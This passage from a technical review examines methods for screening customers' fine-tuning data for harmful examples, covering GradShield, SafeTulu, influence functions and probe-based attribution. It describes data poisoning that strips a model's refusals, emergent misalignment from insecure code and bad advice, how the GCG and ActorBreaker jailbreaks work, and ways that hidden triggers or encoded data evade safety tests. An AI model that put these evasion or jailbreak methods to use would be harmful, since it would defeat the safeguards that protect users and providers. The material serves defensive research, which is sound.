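|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

One round of filtering was enough when up to 30% of the examples were harmful, but at 90% the first round had almost no effect. At that level, harmful examples dominate the fit, and the two curves may be splitting them into more and less extreme groups instead of separating them from the harmless ones. A second round fits new curves to the remaining examples and removes more of them.

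An ASR of 25% is still far too high for the model to be released, so the provider would have to run a third round or reject the job. Rejecting it seems sensible, because a file with 900 harmful answers and 100 dialogue summaries almost certainly comes from an attacker, and using more compute to clean it would mainly benefit that attacker.

### What a flagged job costs

Scoring needs a forward and a backward pass for every example, as one epoch of training does. When Hu and colleagues timed it on an Nvidia RTX 5000, it took about as long as an epoch. They call this a 25% overhead for a typical four-epoch job.

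That figure covers only the scoring. For a flagged job, the provider trains for four epochs on the full file, uses about one epoch's worth of computing for scoring, then trains for up to four more epochs on the filtered file. The total is roughly nine epochs instead of four, an overhead of 125%, and each further round adds about four. The safety tests require additional computing, although a provider that already tests its finished models would run the first one anyway.

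The average compute per job across all customers may still be low. If a fraction *p* of jobs fail the first test and need one round of filtering, the average job takes about 4 + 5*p* epochs. If 2% fail, that is 4.1 epochs, or 2.5% more than if none did. Scoring and filtering every file before training would take five epochs per job. GradShield's order uses less compute as long as fewer than a fifth of jobs fail, and it leaves harmless files alone.

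Hu and colleagues expect an attacker who submits heavily poisoned data to pay the full cost of the repeated training. But a provider that doesn't charge for failed models, such as Microsoft, pays for the attacker's rejected jobs itself.

### What the procedure takes for granted

GradShield relies more heavily on the safety test than a filter that scores every file does. If the first model passes, the service does not check the data, however bad they are. Hu and colleagues assume that the test measures safety accurately, and they explicitly exclude hidden triggers and encoded training data, which customers can use to get past it. Random variation between runs, of the kind Fraser and colleagues measured, also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass in each round.

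The test also has to cover the right behaviour. A model trained on subtly wrong medical advice might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It would then pass a test made up only of such requests, so GradShield would never score the data that caused the problem. Even if a broader test detected the problem, the score measures a shift from "I" to "Sure", which may have little to do with bad medical advice. GradShield's experiments measure only refusals, so they provide no evidence that it can prevent emergent misalignment.

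The model that computes the scores must be safe. When the researchers used fine-tuned models as scorers, those trained only on harmless data still filtered well, but those trained partly on harmful data did not, and new models trained on the examples they let through became highly harmful. This matters in practice because both OpenAI and Microsoft let customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. A provider could avoid the problem by always scoring with the original model, though training would then start from a different model than the one used for scoring.

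### What providers disclose about their screening

The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft already run on finished models resemble the first stage of GradShield. Neither company mentions scoring examples by their effect on safety when it describes its checks. If a model fails, Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit the job, so the customer has to find the examples responsible.

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, is vaguer in its *Service Terms of Use*, where it reserves the right to monitor customers' content "through automated or manual review". Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for a model offered on Tinker, recommends putting filters such as Llama Guard around the finished model but doesn't discuss screening customers' training data. Anyone can also download Inkling's weights and fine-tune them elsewhere, which limits what such screening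 could achieve.

Customers' complaints on OpenAI's forum give a few more clues. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose files were rejected as unsafe insisted that they were clean and could get no explanation of what had triggered the block. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer retrained on a dataset that had previously passed, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. These accounts are unverified, but they show how little a customer can learn about the method behind a rejection.

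A case at Microsoft shows where an effect score might reduce false alarms. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that failed because the content filter found violence in the data. The organisation was building a classifier and said it needed those examples. An effect score could in principle distinguish teaching a model to label violent text from teaching it to help with violence, but GradShield's published tests don't include data of this kind.

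Providers could still be using effect scores privately. They have good reason to keep their methods secret, since an attacker could use the details to design data that pass the filter. OpenAI also helped fund the research by Hu and colleagues. But because OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, other hosts are more likely to use GradShield. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of open models such as Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are available for computing the gradients.

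## SafeTulu: filtering almost a million examples

GradShield's main tests used files of about 1,100 examples. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues, most of them at the data-curation company DatologyAI, used a gradient filter to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts and answers for training chat models. They removed the fifth rated most dangerous and trained several small models on the rest. They call the filtered data SafeTulu and the scoring method SimpleLoRIF.

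### Compressing the gradients

SimpleLoRIF is a cut-down version of the method that *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Both methods use the structure of gradients. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each containing several weight matrices that turn an input vector into an output vector. For a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is the product of the input vector *a* and a vector *b* that measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each number of the output. The gradient for a whole example is the sum of these products over its tokens.

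SimpleLoRIF shrinks the two vectors before multiplying them, so it never has to compute the full gradient. It uses fixed random matrices, *P*<sub>in</sub> and *P*<sub>out</sub>, to reduce each vector to 32 numbers:

$$M = \sum_t \big(P_{\text{out}}^\top b_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t\big)^\top$$

The result is a 32 by 32 table with 1,024 entries. A weight matrix with 1,024 inputs and 3,072 outputs has a gradient with about 3.1 million entries, roughly 3,000 times as many. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so gradients that pointed the same way before projection tend to do so afterwards.

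The second step replaces *M* with the single product *uv*ᵀ that comes closest to it. Since *u* and *v* have 32 numbers each, this takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between two examples is then

$$s = \sum_{\text{matrices}} (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$$

Suppose one example has *u* = (2, 1) and *v* = (1, 3), and a harmful answer has *u*′ = (1, 0) and *v*′ = (1, 1). The two inner products are 2 and 4, so the similarity is their product, 8. Multiplying out both tables, then multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, also gives 8 but takes more arithmetic.

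Li, Le and colleagues found that the single product kept in the second step captured only 31% to 39% of a gradient's squared length on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. To test how much this loss mattered, they took the training examples that the full and compressed gradients each ranked as most influential for a given answer, trained on each set for one step, and measured how much likelier the answer became. The gain was only about 9% smaller with the compressed gradients.

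### Dropping the curvature correction

LoRIF also corrects its scores for curvature, which reduces the weight of directions that many training examples share. SimpleLoRIF leaves out this correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that a filter only needs to rank examples, not estimate their effects accurately.

The correction can change the ranking, so that isn't a sufficient reason. Suppose a harmful answer has the gradient (1, 1) and two training examples have (3, 0) and (0, 2). Their plain inner products with the harmful answer's gradient are 3 and 2. If the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the corrected scores are 0.75 and 2, so the second example now ranks higher.

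The LoRIF experiments suggest that the correction often matters. Li, Le and colleagues used influence scores to predict how GPT-2, a small model, would perform after training on random halves of the data. The rank correlation with the actual results was 0.31 for a standard method with the correction and 0.06 for plain inner products. In the one-step test on OLMo-3-7B, dropping the correction reduced the gain by about a quarter. Finding examples that weaken refusals may be easier, but Reddy and colleagues report no safety test that includes the correction.

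### Stopping after four blocks

SimpleLoRIF runs the backward pass through only the last four blocks, which saves most of that pass's computation and memory. The paper reports a "91.53% speedup", which probably means that scoring takes a little over half the original time, rather than a twelfth of it. The forward pass still runs through the whole model and normally makes up a third of the work, so even skipping the backward pass entirely would make scoring only about three times as fast.

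Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks based on a test with maths data. They trained a model on maths problems, identified the test problems it had newly learned to solve, and checked whether those had gradients closer to the training data than the other test problems did. Using two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and using four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little.

This is not direct evidence about refusals. LARF and DataShield both found that the layers most closely tied to refusing were near the middle of the network, far from the last four blocks. However, Bach and colleagues found a faint link in the final layer, but not in the middle ones, between large gradients and a model's behaviour before safety training. The last four blocks may well be a good choice for safety too, but a test on safety data would have been easy to add.

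Scoring all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 32 examples per second on each GPU. At that rate, one GPU could score a customer's file of 10,000 examples in about five minutes. Scoring was fast partly because it used Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model than any the team then trained. LoRIF took about 68 hours to score 2.2 million examples with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H200, or about nine examples per second.

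### Choosing which fifth to remove

He and colleagues used ten harmful answers as their anchor set, while Reddy and colleagues used 43,469. These all came from a public collection of questions and answers labelled by type of harm (Ji, Hong and colleagues, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). Reddy and colleagues grouped the answers into clusters with similar gradients and compared each Tulu example with the average of its nearest cluster. An example that closely resembles one kind of harm can therefore score high even if it doesn't resemble the other kinds. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of the Tulu examples, about 188,000.

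The score covers the whole answer instead of its first ten tokens, so it can reflect flaws that appear late in a program. But it may also suffer from the dilution that Pan and colleagues found in long answers.

SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchor, although He and colleagues found theirs essential. Without one, a refusal can score high just because it responds to the same kind of request as a harmful answer. This may be why the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two Tulu subsets meant to teach safe behaviour.

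### Testing the filtered data with two attacks

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Olmo-2-1B on SafeTulu, on the full Tulu 3, and on Tulu 3 with a random fifth removed. An appendix adds results for Llama-3.1-8B. The team repeated every run with three seeds.

Most of the experiments described so far used plain harmful requests. These tests used two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's refusals. The first, GCG, adds 20 exclamation marks to a harmful request and changes them over 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. It needs the model's weights, so a user of a hosted model couldn't run it directly.

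The second, ActorBreaker, works through conversation. Another model maps a network of people, organisations and documents connected with the harmful goal. It starts with innocent questions about them and gradually moves towards the goal, rewording any question that the target refuses. The attack counts as a success if any answer along any of its routes is unsafe.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The ± figures are standard errors over three seeds. Earlier tables used standard deviations, which would be about 1.7 times as large here.

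| Attack and model | Full Tulu 3 | Random fifth removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.1 | 37.0% ± 1.5 |
| GCG, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 40.0% ± 0.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| GCG, Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% ± 0.3 | 48.0% ± 1.0 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| GCG, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% ± 0.3 | 9.7% ± 0.7 | 7.0% ± 0.6 |
| ActorBreaker, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.0% ± 4.4 | 41.7% ± 2.7 | 36.3% ± 1.2 |
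| ActorBreaker, Llama-3.2-1B | 42.7% ± 0.7 | 43.3% ± 2.0 | 39.7% ± 0.3 |
| ActorBreaker, Olmo-2-1B | 47.0% ± 1.2 | 46.0% ± 0.6 | 43.3% ± 1.2 |
| ActorBreaker, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% ± 1.5 | 43.7% ± 1.2 | 37.7% ± 2.3 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every row, and it also beat the two rival filters in the study. The improvement was moderate. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. It comes from Qwen under GCG, where the ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. The other two small models improved by 7 to 8 points. The 8B model's ASR fell by 40% in relative terms but by only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random was enough to lower it by 2 points.

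Against ActorBreaker, the gains were 3 to 7 points, and for Qwen and the 8B model they could be partly noise. The best model still gave an unsafe answer for more than a third of the requests. A user of a hosted model could run this attack, so these results are probably the more relevant ones for a provider.

It is harder to tell how much damage the filter prevented, because the results don't include the models' ASRs before training. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the collection is meant to turn base models into assistants, and 110,983 of its prompts, nearly 12%, concern safety and appropriate refusals, so training on it might make some models safer. A furniture shop's file, by contrast, contains no refusals. The experiment therefore shows that a gradient filter can improve a developer's own training mixture, which is somewhat different from screening a customer's upload.

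### Usefulness and the size of the cut

Filtering did little harm to performance on six tests of knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions. For the two Llama models and Olmo, scores after training on SafeTulu were between 1.0 point lower and 2.3 points higher than after training on the full data. Some of these tests couldn't have shown a loss. On medical exam questions, for example, the 1-billion-parameter models scored around 20%, about what they would get by guessing.

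Qwen seemed to improve on all six tests after filtering, with its score for following instructions rising from 37.2% to 46.1%. But the 37.2% has a standard error of 7.4 points, so one of the three runs on the full data probably went badly. Removing a random fifth of the data gave a score of 45.2%.

The models' refusal rates on harmless requests that sound dangerous changed by between −3.8 and +1.6 points, so the models didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything.

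Removing examples at random also did little harm to usefulness, so Tulu 3 evidently has plenty to spare. Removing 200 examples from a customer's dataset of 1,000 could reduce usefulness much more.

Reddy and colleagues also varied how much they removed before training Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the ASR under GCG.

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 38.0% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 39.0% |

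Removing 40% wiped out the benefit. The researchers say that the content-based filter they tested, whose benefit ran out sooner, also starts to remove data that supports safety past a certain point. This is consistent with the lack of a safe anchor, since a larger cut probably removes more of the refusals. The bands in the SQSD experiments had suggested removing up to 60% of a file. With SimpleLoRIF on this dataset, removing that much would probably backfire, and a provider could only find the right amount by training and testing several models.

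### Insecure code before and after training

The same researchers tested whether they could use gradients to identify the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They started with two models that others had fine-tuned on such code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They used these answers as the anchor set to score 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code.

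The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. So in Mistral, training on insecure code pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on harmful answers about other subjects, even though the two kinds of text look almost nothing alike.

The signal depended heavily on which model's gradients were paired with which model's anchor answers. The AUC was 0.832 with the Mistral model's gradients and the Qwen model's harmful answers, but 0.247 when the models were swapped. In the second case, the secure example scored higher in about three out of four pairs, so a filter using that pairing would mostly remove secure code.

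The score may also partly separate familiar code from unfamiliar code, because both models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Using insecure code that neither model had seen would have made a cleaner test.

A provider that screens data before training can only use the original model. When the researchers used the original models to score the same code against the same harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. With 6,000 examples of each kind, chance differences in which code was chosen would rarely move the AUC by more than about 0.01, so the Qwen signal is probably real, but it is nearly useless for filtering. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, removing the top fifth of the combined examples at an AUC of 0.552 would remove about 23% of the insecure code and 17% of the secure code. At an AUC of 0.865, it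 would remove 37% and 3%. The original Mistral model scores secure code above insecure code slightly more often than the reverse.

Among unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

An accurate score can still have a low AUC, because insecure code doesn't harm every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. If insecure code wouldn't harm a small model, a perfect effect score for that model would be the same for secure and insecure code. But this doesn't explain the result for Mistral, which did give misaligned answers after training.

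An untouched model's gradients work for SafeTulu but fail here. Reddy and colleagues suggest this is because the link between insecure code and, say, malicious advice is much less direct than the general loss of safety that SafeTulu targets, and depends more on the particular model and its state. That seems plausible, but we can't compare AUCs because nobody knew in advance which examples were bad in the SafeTulu experiment.

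Emergent misalignment can be partly predicted from a model before it is fine-tuned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close test prompts were to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, though averaging over groups of prompts and picking the best layer inflate that figure. The method also predicts which prompts will elicit misbehaviour, not which training examples will cause it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicted before training whether a dataset would make a given kind of misbehaviour more common, with an AUC of 0.801, but its forecasts apply to whole datasets rather than individual examples.

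Companies that train first and test the result, as in GradShield, can more easily find the individual examples. If the test reveals emergent misalignment, they can compute gradients with the misaligned model and use its bad answers as anchors.

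## Tracing broad misbehaviour to single examples with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a given answer from a trained model. They work for any behaviour that a provider can express as a number, including emergent misalignment, which GradShield's two-word score may miss.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a misaligned answer. If a training example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, its influence on φ is

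$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here ∇φ is the direction in weight space in which the behaviour grows fastest, and ∇ℓ(*z*) is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. The Hessian *H* is a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. All three are computed at the final weights. The gradient *g*(*z*) is defined here as −∇ℓ(*z*), so the influence is ∇φᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), without the minus sign.

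The formula follows from the fact that the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out at the end of a complete training run. Extra weight on *z* adds a pull of ε*g*(*z*), and the weights shift until the dataset pulls back equally hard. For a small shift Δθ, the pull back is *H*Δθ, so Δθ = ε*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*). The change in behaviour is the inner product of this shift with ∇φ. Removing one of *N* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*N*.

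For example, a model with a single weight θ can learn the average of 100 numbers using the loss ½(θ − *x*)², which has a curvature of 1. If the average is 2 and one of the numbers is 6, that number's gradient has size 4, and the formula predicts that removing it lowers the average by 4/100 = 0.04. The actual drop is 0.0404.

Plain gradient similarity leaves out *H*, so it treats all directions as equally easy to move in. But if thousands of other examples hold a weight in place, one example can't move it far, and multiplying by *H*⁻¹ shrinks the score accordingly. This can reverse a ranking, as the SimpleLoRIF example showed.

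### Approximating the curvature

*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so even for one LoRA adapter with 262,144 weights, it has about 69 billion entries. Older methods avoided building *H* by solving for *H*⁻¹∇φ in small steps. This can take thousands of steps, each needing at least as much compute as a gradient, and has to start again for each new behaviour.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that takes less compute, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Like SimpleLoRIF, EK-FAC works with the input vector *a* and the output-sensitivity vector *b* whose product is a weight matrix's gradient for one token.

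The basic version, K-FAC, ignores interactions between different weight matrices, so each matrix gets its own block of *H*. It also assumes that *a* and *b* vary independently. Each block then reduces to two small matrices, the average of *aa*ᵀ (called *A*) and the average of *bb*ᵀ (called *S*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full block would have 281 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* together have about 34 million. Applying the inverse to a gradient arranged as a table *V* means computing *S*⁻¹*VA*⁻¹.

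K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer's two inputs have average squares of 4 and 1, and its two output sensitivities have average squares of 1 and 9. K-FAC gives the weight from the first input to the second output a curvature of 4 × 9 = 36. If the first input is large only when the sensitivity to the second output is near zero, the true curvature is much lower. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from whole gradients. It also adds a small constant to every curvature, because dividing by a value near zero would produce enormous scores.

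A provider has to fit *A*, *S* and the corrections once for each trained model. It then computes *H*⁻¹∇φ once per behaviour and takes its inner product with each example's gradient, so the scoring itself uses about as much compute as an ordinary gradient method.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning runs usually stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as more local predictions of how the finished model would change if it gave *z* more weight while staying close to its current weights and outputs. EK-FAC estimates matched that change better than plain inner products did, but Grosse and colleagues did not check the estimates against full retraining.

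Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Bergson*, with a small model. They ran 400 fine-tunes of GPT-2, each on a different part of a dataset, and compared the resulting losses on 50 test texts with the predictions. The rank correlation was only 0.257 for EK-FAC, but 0.983 for MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of the training run. A correlation of 0.257 may still be enough for a filter, because removing the top fifth of a ranking changes the data much more systematically than removing a random part.

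MAGIC needs a training run whose intermediate states can be saved or recomputed, which a fine-tuning company can arrange. Quirke and colleagues also used it on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA on texts about hazardous biology. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a test of that knowledge by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal. They did not test it on refusals or misalignment, which would be well worth doing.

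In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether the ten top-ranked training sentences contained that construction or fact. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten reached 86% for one construction but never exceeded 35% for facts.

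Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, a sentence might mention only Paris when the fact was about Paris and France. So if a provider tells a customer that an example was influential, the customer can't assume that it shows the bad behaviour. Some top-ranked sentences were fragments, such as a place name and a date. The researchers attribute this to normalising the gradients, which seems to have created a bias towards short answers here, although it had removed one in earlier methods.

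### Which bad advice misaligns a model most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used influence functions to study emergent misalignment. They trained OLMo 3 7B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,900 examples from each of three sets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They then asked 44 questions outside the training subject, collected ten answers to each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned.

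They defined φ using the misaligned model's answers, weighting each by how far its score was from the average for its question. If three answers to a question score 1, 7 and 7, the average is 5, so the first counts 4 towards misalignment and the other two each count 2 against it. Like He and colleagues' safe anchor, this weighting cancels whatever good and bad answers share.

The team then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again 12 times for each filter, using four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. For comparison, they ranked examples with WildGuard, a content filter that judges whether requests and answers are harmful. The table gives approximate results for the career advice.

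| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Random fifth removed | 45% |
| Most influential fifth removed | 40% |
| Least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |
| Fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard removed | little change |
| Fifth rated least harmful by WildGuard removed | 47% |

The ranking contains information that the content filter's ranking does not. Removing the most influential examples also left ten other Qwen and Llama models less misaligned than removing the least influential ones did, although scores generally worked best on the model that had produced them. Scores based on half of the test questions worked about as well as scores based on all 44, so the method doesn't need every test question in advance.

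EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity on these datasets and takes much longer, so the team used gradient similarity for most of its comparisons between models. The curvature correction made a bigger difference in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, but those models were trained from scratch, and a provider fine-tuning with LoRA may not need it.

The most and least influential examples look different, but not dramatically so. One of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post at random on social media and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. When a language model rated the advice on several qualities, obvious wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. Answer length and training loss predicted very little of it. Choosing training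 data by the model's ratings changed misalignment less than choosing by influence did, so the researchers still don't know what makes an example influential.

### A file that is bad throughout

A model trained without the worst fifth of the career advice still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Removing more examples would not have fixed the dataset. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295 of them, misaligned the model slightly more than training on all of them. The rate reached about 60% with the most influential 5% and was still around 20% with the least harmful selections. The misalignment mostly disappeared only when the team cut the dataset to 1%, or 59 examples. Even then, much of it returned when they trained on the most influential 1% and repeated those examples to keep the number of training steps the same.

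The middle of the ranking was informative too. The team split the data into tenths and trained a model on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced a rate about 20 points lower. The bad-advice files have no comparably safe part, whereas in the SQSD experiments the lowest-scoring fifth of Alpaca or Dolly did little damage, so a provider could have kept that part of the file.

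An example's rank therefore measures only how it compares with the rest of the file. A provider that always removes the top-ranked fifth of examples would reduce a 45% misalignment rate only to 40%, and might count that as a success. The provider needs to test the filtered model and be willing to reject the fine-tuning job, as GradShield does.

In this case, the content filter WildGuard labelled the bad advice unsafe, so a provider that ran it before training would have had reason to reject the whole file. The filter was weak at ranking one piece of bad advice against another, but a provider does not need that ranking to reject the file. Subtler errors would be harder for WildGuard to detect.

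### Half good advice, half bad

Customers' files are more likely to mix good and bad examples, so the team also trained on a half-and-half mixture. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC, but it did not work better as a filter. The paper's main text is inconsistent, describing the two filters as equally effective in one place and EK-FAC as better in another. In the detailed results, removing the top fifth of examples as ranked by EK-FAC left the models slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad advice.

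This is probably because EK-FAC removed the more damaging examples. As in the GradShield tests, the share of bad examples caught was a poor predictor of the result.

But the size of the cut suited EK-FAC. Half the file was bad advice and each filter removed only a fifth of the file, so even a perfect classifier would have left 30 bad examples for every 50 good ones. WildGuard could have removed nearly all the bad advice if it had cut half the file. If EK-FAC's scores for good and bad advice follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9171 implies that cutting half the file by EK-FAC score would leave about 16% of the bad advice and remove about 16% of the good. (Under the same assumption, 97% of the top fifth would be bad, close to the measured 96%.) For a mixture like this, a provider should probably use the content filter and remove everything it flags.

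The two filters were equally good at choosing safe data. Models trained only on the fifth of the data that either filter ranked safest showed no emergent misalignment. Ranking examples can isolate a safe subset when the file contains enough good ones.

### Replacing the answer with a concept

An influence function estimates which training examples made a given answer more likely, but much of the answer may be unrelated to the misbehaviour, as Pan and colleagues found with long unsafe answers. The EleutherAI team reduced this problem by contrasting good and bad answers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures influence on a direction in the model's activations rather than on the answer's probability.

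If *v* is a direction for a concept such as "evil", and *a*(*x*) is the activation at one layer for a test text *x*, the behaviour becomes φ = *v*·*a*(*x*). The rest of the calculation stays the same:

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

In one example, a misaligned answer about revenge also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and oppression.

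They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets, each half good and half bad: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and school maths. A judge scored the trained models' answers for evil from 0 to 100. Removing data by Concept Influence worked best on all four. The full insecure code dataset barely misaligned the model, with a score near 1, but training only on the examples ranked most influential gave scores about ten times as high. A filter might therefore find dangerous examples whose effect the rest of the dataset had hidden.

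Concept Influence may have had an advantage here, because its direction and the judge targeted the same trait. A provider would also have to know which trait to look for.

Kowal and colleagues then show that simplifying this formula gives activation scores. They first replace *H* with the identity matrix and ignore how a weight change made for one text carries over to another. The score becomes the inner product of *v* with the change in activation that the training example calls for. They then approximate that change by the difference between the activations of the target answer and the model's own answer, which gives a score of the same form as DataShield's. Dropping the model's own answer simplifies the score further. The table shows how long each version took to score 1,000 examples.

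| Method | What it compares with the concept direction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Target answer's activation | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Target answer's activation minus the model's own | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect of training on the concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | None (uses the test answer's probability) | 1,161 seconds |

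The times for the two slow methods exclude fitting the curvature. At these rates, 10,000 examples would take under ten minutes with the vector filter and over three hours with Concept Influence. Both shortcuts also work on the original model, so a provider can use them before training.

The simplifications are drastic, and they affect the results. The shortcuts did well on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the behaviour under test. They were less reliable on wrong answers to maths problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum contains little that looks evil, so there is little for a score based only on activations to detect. The extra computation an influence function requires is easiest to justify in these cases.

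### Filtering real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B, a base model that follows instructions poorly, on the English part. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The vector filter needed the least computation and did best. Trained on only the 5% of examples that this filter rated safest, the model also scored 67 on the conversation test, and its evil score was 0.8, avoiding about five-sixths of the increase in that score. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

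Some of the improvement may come from training on only a twentieth of the data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training data. The increase from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale was also small to begin with. OASST1 teaches a general skill that a few hundred good conversations can evidently convey, but a furniture shop that uploaded 300 emails would have only 15 left after keeping 5%.

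### Tracing a fault in preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri traced the source of OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction. The model began complying during DPO training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. They found 150 requests that the model refused before this stage and answered after it. For each request, they subtracted the activation of the refusal from that of the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a single direction, the probe.

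For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the accepted answer's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs produced the 63% reduction mentioned earlier. Swapping the two labels in those pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% and slightly lowered maths performance. The answers came from 20 language models, and leaving out those from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%.

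Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost about $30. A gradient method adapted from LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and using GPT-5-mini to judge every answer cost $500. But the other two methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 requests, which the gradient method also needed. For each of 8,000 candidate requests, the researchers generated 100 answers from each of two models, both with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then had to score all 3.2 million answers, which would cost about $2,100 at the price per answer of the $500 judging run. For a single investigation, the judge was therefore probably the cheapest of the three. A provider whose safety test has already produced plenty of bad answers would avoid most of the search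 for requests.

The same approach failed on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), removing 60,000 training pairs did not reduce it. The paper concludes that the behaviour is spread thinly across the data. If so, a filter would have no small group of examples to remove. However, the study used a slightly different probe, measuring each answer with the model that wrote it, whereas Xiao and Aranguri measured both answers with the model from before DPO. Unrelated changes between the two models could have added noise to the probe's direction, so a poor probe may explain part of the failure.

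## Trial training runs and small proxy models

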